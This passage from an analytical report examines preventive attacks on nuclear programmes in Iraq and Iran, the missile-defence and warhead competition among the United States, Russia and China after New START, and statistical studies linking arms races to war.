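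If the cost of an attack falls from 2 to 1, the rival's threshold drops to 10 per cent, and nine out of ten attacks at that threshold are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise find in their full model that states are more likely to attack targets that are not arming when preventive wars are more effective. If a government can destroy a programme reliably and at low cost, other states are discouraged from arming, but the government is also readier to act on weak suspicions.

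### Iraq, 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate reported that most American agencies believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. They thought it would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it obtained bomb material from abroad. A leading piece of evidence was a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Energy Department specialists thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that the programme had restarted.

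UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since then. The invasion therefore did not delay an Iraqi bomb, because Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

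Iraq had hidden a large programme in the 1980s, so the lack of evidence did not reassure American officials. Many of them also expected a quick and cheap war. In the model, both a history of concealment and a low cost of attack make a mistaken war more likely. Saddam could have done more to prove that he had disarmed, but according to the Survey Group he also wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction.

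The model explains the timing of the war less well. Inspectors were reducing the uncertainty that, according to the model, causes war, and a government that mainly wanted to know whether Iraq was arming would have given them more time. The Bush administration distrusted inspections, but it also had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam.

### Waiting until a bomb seems near

A state that suspects its rival of seeking a bomb can also watch and wait, like the leader in Bas and Coe's model of the atomic monopoly. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) applies similar reasoning to a nuclear programme whose progress the observer sees only imperfectly. If the two states have not reached a deal, the observer still waits until success seems imminent, but it may attack because it wrongly believes that a bomb is close.

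Bas and Coe compared these predictions with the historical record. Contrary to earlier studies, they found that the progress of a nuclear programme, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most confrontations between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker developed and ended. This finding also helps explain the timing of attacks. Explanations such as Fuhrmann's rely on old enmities and types of government, which change too slowly to explain why an attack comes in a particular year.

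They also conclude that efforts to delay nuclear programmes or monitor them better may encourage proliferation. One likely reason is that an observer confident of stopping the programme later has less incentive to offer concessions now. Without the prospect of a deal, the target has less to lose by going ahead.

Israel attacked Osirak well before Iraq was close to a bomb, so the case fits the model only loosely. But a state watching a rival's programme should wait only as long as an attack would still work with acceptable consequences, and at Osirak that period would have ended once the reactor started operating.

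### Iran, June 2025

Iran had long enriched uranium in plants it declared to the IAEA, and it denied wanting a bomb. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe Iran halted work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some outside experts think it secretly preserved key parts of that effort. USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* reports the official assessment that, as of September 2024, Iran was not building a weapon but had put itself in a better position to do so.

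Before the attacks of June 2025, American agencies thought that Iran could probably make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in about three to six months, according to a Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco in May 2026. The estimate was short because Iran had already enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, and enrichment removes the others. Ignoring losses, reaching 60 per cent means removing about 988 of the 993 unwanted atoms. Reaching 90 per cent, the usual level for a bomb, means removing only about four more.

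Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The day before, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later.

The attacks put nearly 22,000 Iranian centrifuges out of action, according to an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute could identify no way for the three bombed plants to produce weapon-grade uranium. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes satellite images showing damage to the factory that made centrifuges and the destruction of plants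 that prepared uranium for enrichment. Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists.

American agencies nevertheless estimated that the attacks had added only about six months, bringing the total to between nine months and a year. The most important material, uranium enriched to 60 per cent, was easy to move or bury, and it needed so little further enrichment that a plant smaller than Natanz would be enough. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) put the stockpile of this uranium at 440.9 kilograms when the war began. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten bombs.

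Debs and Monteiro's model does not easily explain these events. Inspectors had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms, so the investment was highly visible and the threat of attack should have deterred Iran from making it. Iran may have believed that it was safe as long as it did not enrich to 90 per cent or build a warhead, while Israel was prepared to attack earlier. Attacking had also become less risky for Israel, because in 2024 it had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had relied on to deter it. A stockpile that Iran could accumulate safely in 2023 was much more dangerous to own by 2025. The model can guarantee peace only if both sides know what will bring an attack, and here neither the threshold for an attack nor its risk to Israel was fixed.

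### Iran's response and the war of 2026

In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In Cairo in September, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed with the agency on procedures for new inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for reports on the uranium. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. Iran refused access, arguing that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

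The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. The IAEA could not tell its members whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, as AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026) reported on 27 February. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

This second attack was much larger than the first but did less damage to the nuclear programme. According to the IAEA, it damaged the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severely damaged a plant at Khondab that produced heavy water, which some reactors use. Israel also struck a uranium-processing facility. American attacks concentrated on conventional forces, arms factories and the leadership. In May, Slattery and colleagues reported that the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon had not changed. Eric Brewer,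 a former senior intelligence analyst, told them that the uranium was probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops to seize it.

The estimate may understate the damage. David Albright, a former UN inspector, argued that killing scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Officials including the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the destruction of Iran's air defences had made it harder for the country to protect its nuclear sites during a rush to build a bomb. But the attacks may also have made Iran's leaders keener to build one. American agencies believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear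 weapons*.

A ceasefire took effect in early April. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). They had 60 days to agree the details. Fighting resumed within weeks. RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Agrees To Further Talks With Iran* reports that President Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to more talks. The deadline of 17 August passed without a deal.

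### The position in December 2026

Nobody outside Iran can say where all of its highly enriched uranium is. The IAEA believed that about half was in the Isfahan tunnels but has been unable to check. At the IAEA's November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) adds that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency also does not know the exact location of the enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

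Another worry is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex with a declared connection to the enrichment programme. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies it as a place where Iran might rebuild everything from centrifuge part production to enrichment. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike it, as Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) noted in September.

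The two governments were still exchanging proposals through Qatar and Pakistan in November. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reported that Trump had given his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting. By 21 November the talks had stalled over Iran's enriched uranium. According to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, while Iran was willing to negotiate over the 60 per cent material but would not send it abroad. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated this refusal in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

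Iranian officials gave conflicting signals in early December. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that on 5 December Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations. In an interview published the next day, he said Washington could earn Iran's trust by meeting its seven demands or by taking steps that would allow technical talks about them, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). But on 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the supreme leader had not authorised talks. Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged sites.

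The commitment problem also applies to Iran's stronger enemies, who cannot easily promise to leave it alone once it has given up the uranium. Araghchi asked in November what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later, and pointed out that fighting had restarted 15 days after the June ceasefire. The stockpile is Iran's main bargaining asset, but it also gives the United States and Israel a reason to attack again.

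### Whether the attackers would have struck anyway

These programmes may not have caused the attacks, and the attackers might have struck their enemies anyway. Half of the attacks in Fuhrmann's record took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy and industry, so it would probably have attacked Iran just as heavily if the plant had not existed. Two more attacks, in 1993 and 1998, were part of a long American confrontation with Saddam.

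This argument is much weaker for the Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007. In each, Israel destroyed one reactor and did not go on to attack other targets, which makes little sense unless the reactor was the reason. Attacks that governments considered also count against the argument. The Soviet Union had no plan to bomb South Africa for other reasons, and it approached Washington only after detecting apparent preparations for a nuclear test.

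The two attacks on Iran fall between these extremes. Israel and Iran had already exchanged direct strikes in April and October 2024, so they might have fought again regardless of Iran's progress at Natanz. But Israel started the 2025 war when Iran could have had a bomb within months, as Bas and Coe's model would predict. The 2026 war had several other aims, including overthrowing the government, and most American strikes hit targets with no direct connection to the nuclear programme. Hostility seems to determine which programmes are at risk of attack, and a programme's progress helps determine when it is attacked.

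### Time bought and warning lost

The raid on al Kibar is the best case for attacking an unfinished nuclear programme. Syria was building a single reactor with North Korean help and could not replace it by itself. After the raid it bulldozed the remains, and no evidence has emerged that it tried again. Iraq in 1981 also depended on one foreign reactor, but it had the money and scientists to try another method. By 2025 Iran had the knowledge, the uranium and several sites, and bombing could destroy only some of these.

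Under the timing rule, the attacks may have reduced the warning that Iran's enemies would get. Before June 2025, Iran needed at least three to six months to build a bomb. If inspectors would have noticed missing uranium within a month, the United States and Israel could expect two to five months of warning. Iran now needs nine months to a year, but much of that work could go undetected. If foreign intelligence took eight months to notice it, only one to four months would remain. The attacks increased the warning time only if they delayed detection by less than the six months they added to the time Iran needs to build a bomb.

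Israeli and American spies may well notice sooner than that, since they found Iran's leaders and scientists in both wars. But they would have to detect a small plant in a tunnel, whereas inspectors could weigh the uranium. Iraq's secret programme of the 1980s went largely undetected until after the Gulf War.

On this evidence, attacks have usually delayed nuclear programmes, from about six months in Iran to perhaps several years in Iraq, and have driven the surviving programmes underground. The delay was useful only if something else ended the programme before it could recover. The war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme, but Israel could not have planned them in 1981. Neither talks nor a second war had ended Iran's programme by December 2026.

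## The United States, Russia and China: missile defence, sensors and new missiles today

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. China had never accepted limits on its own forces. The three states are now competing to develop missile defences, weapons that can evade them, and sensors that can find hidden missiles. Most of these technologies have Cold War predecessors, but each government now faces two other large nuclear powers.

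### From the ABM Treaty to the end of New START

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice. The treaty banned missile defences covering the whole country, and Bush wanted one that could stop a few missiles from a state such as North Korea or Iran. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The American system eventually had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack, but no treaty prevented the United States from building many more.

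New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges, which in Chyba's view made crises safer by reassuring each side that the other had no secret advantage. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Before the treaty expired, President Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an account of the following six months in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

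*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August without negotiations. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", because a replacement for New START would take a long time to work out (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

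### Missiles that evade defences

A ballistic missile's warhead coasts through space on a predictable path, so a defender can calculate where to intercept it. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket in the upper atmosphere and manoeuvres towards its target. It flies too low for interceptors that work only in space, and its path is hard to predict.

In March 2018 Putin presented several weapons designed to evade missile defences and called them a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included Avangard, a glide vehicle; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could approach from any direction; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Avangard entered service in December 2019, but it originated in a Soviet response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. China has deployed a glide vehicle on a medium-range missile, and in 2021 it tested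 one that flew around the globe before descending.

These weapons help Russia and China preserve their ability to retaliate despite a future missile defence. Their speed matters less than their name suggests. Chyba points out that ordinary ballistic warheads already re-enter the atmosphere at up to 24 times the speed of sound. He cites the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin's calculation that an American submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away takes only 14 minutes to arrive, so a glide vehicle might not shorten the warning.

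The manoeuvrability of glide vehicles could be more dangerous in a crisis. The defence analyst Dean Wilkening argues that nobody could tell what a glide vehicle was aimed at until the last few minutes of its flight. Chinese leaders might therefore mistake an American attack on conventional forces for one on their nuclear missiles. Two American air force scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested that the United States might need an artificial intelligence system to direct its nuclear response, because new Russian weapons could leave people too little time to decide. Chyba objects that such a system would be prone to serious errors. The Soviet government had rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter.

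### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The plan, now called Golden Dome, is far more ambitious than the system Bush began, because a defence against "peers" would have to work against Russia and China. According to AP (2026), Trump estimated in 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational by the end of his term in January 2029.

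In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion to build and run for 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that most of the money, $743 billion including operations, would go on 7,800 interceptors in orbit. That is about $95 million each. They would be based in space to hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, before it releases warheads and decoys. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment most of the interceptors are too far away to help. A rival that can launch a few more missiles at once from the same area can therefore force the defender to add many interceptors.

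General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says it will cost $185 billion over ten years and that outside estimators misunderstand its design. The Pentagon had kept the design secret and refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the first public details, which Guetlein gave in September 2026. The Pentagon planned to link existing systems by 2028 to defend against a small state's missiles or a surprise attack on American leaders. It planned to add new technologies, including directed-energy weapons, by 2035. Twelve companies had passed the first ground tests for space interceptors, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027.

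Congress may not pay for all of this. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in November that Senate appropriators had cut the request and warned that the programme's reliance on special budget legislation threatened its success. The programme's deputy director replied that work was continuing with the previous year's money (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

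Even the system whose cost the CBO estimated could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the office's conclusion that the strategic consequences would depend on how capable a rival believed the defence to be. As with earlier defences, the worry is how well it could stop the missiles that survived an American first strike. If such a strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's long-range warheads and the defence stopped three-quarters of the rest, a force of 100 warheads would deliver two or three, a force of 400 would deliver ten, and a force of 1,000 would deliver 25. If Chinese planners think even roughly this way, they have a reason to build more warheads.

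### China's build-up

Zhang (2026) notes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China began building 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three northern desert fields in March 2020. It is also adding 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles in the mountains. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American intercontinental missile force.

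Satellites can photograph China's new desert silos but not what is inside them. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite pictures, though they could easily have missed it. They can reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. In spring 2024 they saw covers over more than 30 silos, probably for repairs. American intelligence had reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly.

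Even empty silos have some value. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to aim at each one separately. If China had loaded 100 of the 320 and the United States did not know which, an attack with two warheads per silo would use 640 warheads to destroy at most 100 missiles.

China is also preparing to launch its missiles before an attack can destroy them. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon said that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes (Korda, 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). If a submarine-launched missile took 14 minutes to arrive, China would have about ten minutes left to confirm the attack, decide and fire. In a Chinese exercise in 2021, a missile unit was told that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander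 launched immediately. Kristensen and colleagues caution that such preparations do not prove China has given up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

### The Pentagon's forecasts

American forecasts of the Chinese arsenal have been badly wrong in both directions. The table uses the Pentagon's own later counts where they exist.

| Date of forecast | Forecast of Chinese warheads | What followed |
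|---|---|---|
| 1984 | More than 800 by 1994 | Still in the low 200s in 2020 |
| 1999 | Over 460 by 2020 | In the low 200s in 2020 |
| 2020 | Twice the low 200s within a decade | More than 400 by 2022 |
| 2021 | 700 by 2027 and up to 1,000 by 2030 | In the low 600s in 2024 and about 620 in mid-2026 |
| 2022 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Later reports left this forecast out |
| 2025 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Not yet known |

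The 1984 forecast assumed a build-up that did not happen. The 2020 forecast appeared in the year China started digging the silos and was out of date within two years. China was earlier adding about 100 warheads a year, according to the Pentagon assessment reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but growth has since slowed. To get from 620 warheads in mid-2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 85 a year. That is possible, but production would have to return almost to its earlier rate.

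China would probably need to produce new bomb material to go much beyond 1,000 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues report that two breeder reactors on the coast could, by some estimates, produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at 4 kilograms each. China says the reactors are for civilian use, and Zhang considers bomb material a weaker constraint than many analysts assume. If China does need new material, other states would have warning of a larger build-up, because they can watch large reactors being built and started. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

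### Accuracy and sensors

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. States have traditionally protected their weapons by putting them in hardened shelters and by hiding them. Lieber and Press think that accurate warheads have largely defeated hardening and better sensors are steadily making weapons harder to hide.

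Their evidence on accuracy is strong. They calculate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that the most powerful type had about an 80 per cent chance by 2017. If warheads fail independently, aiming two at each of 100 silos would leave about 83 intact with the older type and about four with the newer one. Silos therefore protect China's missiles mainly by using up the attacker's warheads.

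The argument about hiding missiles is more uncertain. Satellites, drones, radar and the computers that process their data have all improved, but states with mobile missiles can use tunnels, difficult terrain, decoys and jamming. Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to stop China from retaliating with some missiles, because it has launchers in tunnels across vast mountain ranges. This is a convincing argument that a first strike could not destroy all of China's missiles, but it is less reassuring if a defence like Golden Dome might stop the few that survive.

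### Chyba's three tests applied to satellite tracking

Chyba proposes judging a new technology's effect on stability by how fast it advances and spreads, how it affects deterrence and defence, and how it affects decisions in a crisis. One of his examples is a large group of satellites that could use artificial intelligence to track road-mobile missile launchers almost continuously.

Private companies are driving much of the progress in satellite imaging. When Chyba wrote in 2020, Planet Labs was photographing all of the Earth's land every day with more than 300 small satellites. Another company planned hourly radar images that could show objects less than a metre across, even through cloud. Other states could buy or copy such systems, so no one is likely to keep a monopoly for long. States can count a rival's satellites and observe their orbits, but they cannot see how well its software interprets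 the images, so they may plan for the worst.

To destroy a moving launcher, an attacker must know where it will be when the warhead arrives. Suppose the launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction and the warhead takes 14 minutes to reach it.

| Age of the last sighting at launch | Farthest the launcher could have gone | Area to cover |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 49 km | About 7,600 sq km |
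| Five minutes | 13 km | About 500 sq km |
| None | 9 km | About 270 sq km |

Roads and mountains would make the real areas smaller. But even perfect tracking up to the moment of launch leaves a large area to search, unless the attacker can correct the weapon's course in flight. Accurate glide vehicles could make tracking much more dangerous by allowing such corrections.

Chyba thinks some responses by the country under observation would be safer than others. Decoys would make a first strike harder, but they would also make a future treaty harder to verify. Jamming or blinding the satellites might protect the launchers, but the other side could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

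A government that thought even its mobile missiles were exposed might plan to launch them on warning of an attack. In a crisis, people on both sides would have to interpret huge amounts of data quickly, and might trust a computer's judgement because they had no time to check it. Chyba draws here on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are especially likely in systems that are very complex and too fast for people to intervene.

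Tracking would probably be most harmful on the third test, because it could cause dangerous behaviour long before it worked well enough for a disarming strike. Whether more advanced AI could ever make such a strike possible is much more speculative. Chyba notes that states could limit the number of satellites by treaty and verify the limit easily, but the United States would have to give up a possible way to reduce damage in a war.

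### Why a third power complicates the balance

The earlier missile model shows the difficulty. Suppose that three states have 200 missiles each, that each attacking missile destroys half an enemy missile on average, and that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If one rival attacked with all its missiles, a state would have 100 left, just enough for deterrence. If both rivals attacked together, it would have none left.

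A state that feared a joint attack would need 300 missiles to have 100 left afterwards. But an attack by those 300 would leave either rival with only 50, so both would have to build more even if neither had planned to attack. If all three had equal forces, none could keep a reserve after a joint attack, however many missiles they had, unless each attacking missile destroyed less than half an enemy missile on average. The three states also could not each achieve parity with the other two combined.

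A third power can also make an attack less attractive. A state that fired all 200 of its missiles at one rival would have none left to deter the other. The danger of a joint attack depends on politics too, because Russia and China would have to trust each other enough to risk a nuclear war together.

How many warheads the United States needs depends on what it wants to target. Aiming two at each of China's 350 new silos would take 700, or 45 per cent of the 1,550 that New START allowed. A congressional commission argued in 2023 that the country should prepare to put stored warheads back on its missiles. Russia would have to assume that these warheads could be aimed at it too. If the United States wanted only to be able to retaliate against Chinese cities, the new silos would require few or no extra warheads. Kristensen and colleagues add that even a strategy of targeting nuclear forces does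 not require aiming at every silo at once.

### Who is reacting to whom

American officials have described China's build-up as a "strategic breakout" and a bid to match the United States. In their view, an American force designed for Russia alone is no longer enough. The build-up was rapid by Chinese standards but hardly a breakout in the strict sense. After more than six years, many silos may still be empty, and the United States could return stored warheads to its missiles much faster than China could build new ones.

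Moscow traces the problem to 2002, when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and says Washington later refused to keep the last limits. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the end of New START on American readiness to use these stored warheads, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). The American withdrawal did remove an important restraint. But Russia could get past 44 interceptors without an underwater drone, and it had already weakened New START by suspending its participation in 2023.

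The Chinese government says it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires and takes no part in any arms race. It has barely acknowledged the silos. Zhang gives a fuller explanation based on Chinese sources. In the 1980s China stopped expanding its force once it could retaliate against Soviet cities, although it had almost no means of reaching the United States. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16. They mainly feared that American counterforce weapons and missile defences would leave them unable to retaliate. By Zhang's dates, China planned the build-up before Golden Dome was announced, so Golden Dome cannot have caused it, though it may prolong it.

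According to Semafor's summary, Tong Zhao, another specialist on China's nuclear policy, offers a more political explanation. He argues that Beijing believed its apparent weakness was inviting the United States to be more assertive, and wanted to undermine American confidence in US dominance. Zhang thinks the size of the build-up depends heavily on American choices, so limiting US missile defences should slow it. If Zhao is right, China might continue anyway. Zhang's account better explains the emphasis on silos and early warning, but a secure force would also serve the purpose Zhao describes.

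Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A freeze at current numbers would make that inferiority permanent, while equal limits near the former New START level would let China more than double its force. A similar conflict over who would be left behind helped prevent a ban on MIRVs in the 1970s.

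## What statistical studies of arms races and war have found

Famous arms races may be unrepresentative, because people remember the ones that ended in war or nearly did. Since the late 1970s, political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of disputes or rivalries over a century or more, to see how often those with an arms race led to war and how often those without one did. Most of these studies measure arming by military spending or troop numbers, so their results apply more directly to races in quantity than to races in technology.

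### Wallace's count and its critics

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, asked whether a serious dispute between two major powers was more likely to become a war if both had been arming quickly. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending, used it to estimate how fast spending was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two rates together. He counted a high product as an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race and 3 of the 71 without one. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of escalation, and might well help to cause it.

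Critics questioned both his index and his list of disputes. He never published the index values, so nobody could check them. The index also multiplied the two states' growth rates, so one state could produce a high score almost by itself. If one state's spending grows by 20 per cent a year and its rival's by 2 per cent, the product is 40, which is higher than the 36 that results when both grow by 6 per cent.

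Wallace's treatment of the world wars was a bigger problem. He counted each pair of opposing powers separately, so a war between three allies and two enemies could count as six wars. Much of his evidence came from such pairs, including the Soviet Union and Japan, which went to war in 1945, when the Second World War was almost over. Many of the powers were joining a war that others had begun, so the pairs were not independent evidence.

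Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, recoded disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, revised the index, and found no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation. Only 25 per cent of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them.

Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing two of the critics' own measures on different lists of disputes. She found a positive relationship between arming and escalation whichever measure or list she used, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table compares Wallace's result with one of Diehl's and one of Sample's. Sample's result used Diehl's measure and a longer list of disputes.

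| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Share that became wars | Disputes without an arms race | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 82% | 71 | 4% |
| Diehl | 13 | 23% | 73 | 12% |
| Sample (1997) | 53 | 26% | 204 | 8% |

In Sample's data, 31 of the 257 disputes became wars. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes with a race should have ended in war, but 14 did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand samples, provided that the disputes were independent. Diehl's figures show a difference in the same direction, but he had only 13 disputes with a race, so one war more or less would change the share that ended in war, 23 per cent, by almost eight percentage points. He had too few cases to establish a link or rule one out.

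Together, Diehl's and Sample's figures suggest that disputes between states in an arms race become wars two or three times as often as other disputes. Wallace's figures had implied a ratio of twenty. Most disputes between states in an arms race end without war, and 17 of the 31 wars in Sample's data had no arms race before them.

### The change after 1945

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the study from major powers to all states. Mutual build-ups made escalation more likely in disputes between two major states and between two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others under almost all circumstances.

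For major states, the pattern disappeared after the Second World War. This fits the Cold War, when the superpowers armed heavily for decades without fighting each other, and nuclear deterrence is an obvious explanation. But the patterns for the other two groups of disputes also changed substantially after 1945, and most of the states in them had no nuclear weapons. Something else may therefore have changed, such as the alliances the superpowers built or the kinds of territory states were willing to fight over.

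Forty years without a nuclear war is too short a period to rule out a small annual risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each year from 1949 to 1991, the superpowers would still have had about a two-in-three chance of avoiding it. Statistics on wars therefore cannot distinguish a risk of that size from completely reliable deterrence.

### Races that might have prevented a dispute

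Studies that look only at disputes cannot show whether arms races deter them, because in every case they examine, deterrence has failed. Suppose an arms race halves the yearly chance of a dispute, from 10 to 5 per cent, but doubles the chance that a dispute becomes a war, from 10 to 20 per cent. The yearly risk of war is 1 per cent either way, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that the arms race had doubled it.

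Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races independently of disputes, so they could count races that no dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states whose leaders regarded each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals had more disputes and more wars while they were racing, the opposite of what would be expected if races deterred conflict. The result held when the start of a dispute and its escalation were modelled separately.

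This is the strongest statistical evidence against the idea that arms races usually keep the peace. But it concerns conventional arms and does little to show whether a secure nuclear force deters attack.

In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found that arms races between enduring rivals added to the risk of war only in the later phases of the rivalry. This suggests that a build-up matters most when states have already fought or threatened each other several times and expect to do so again. If arming were dangerous by itself, it should have added to the risk in the early years too.

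### Studies since 2020

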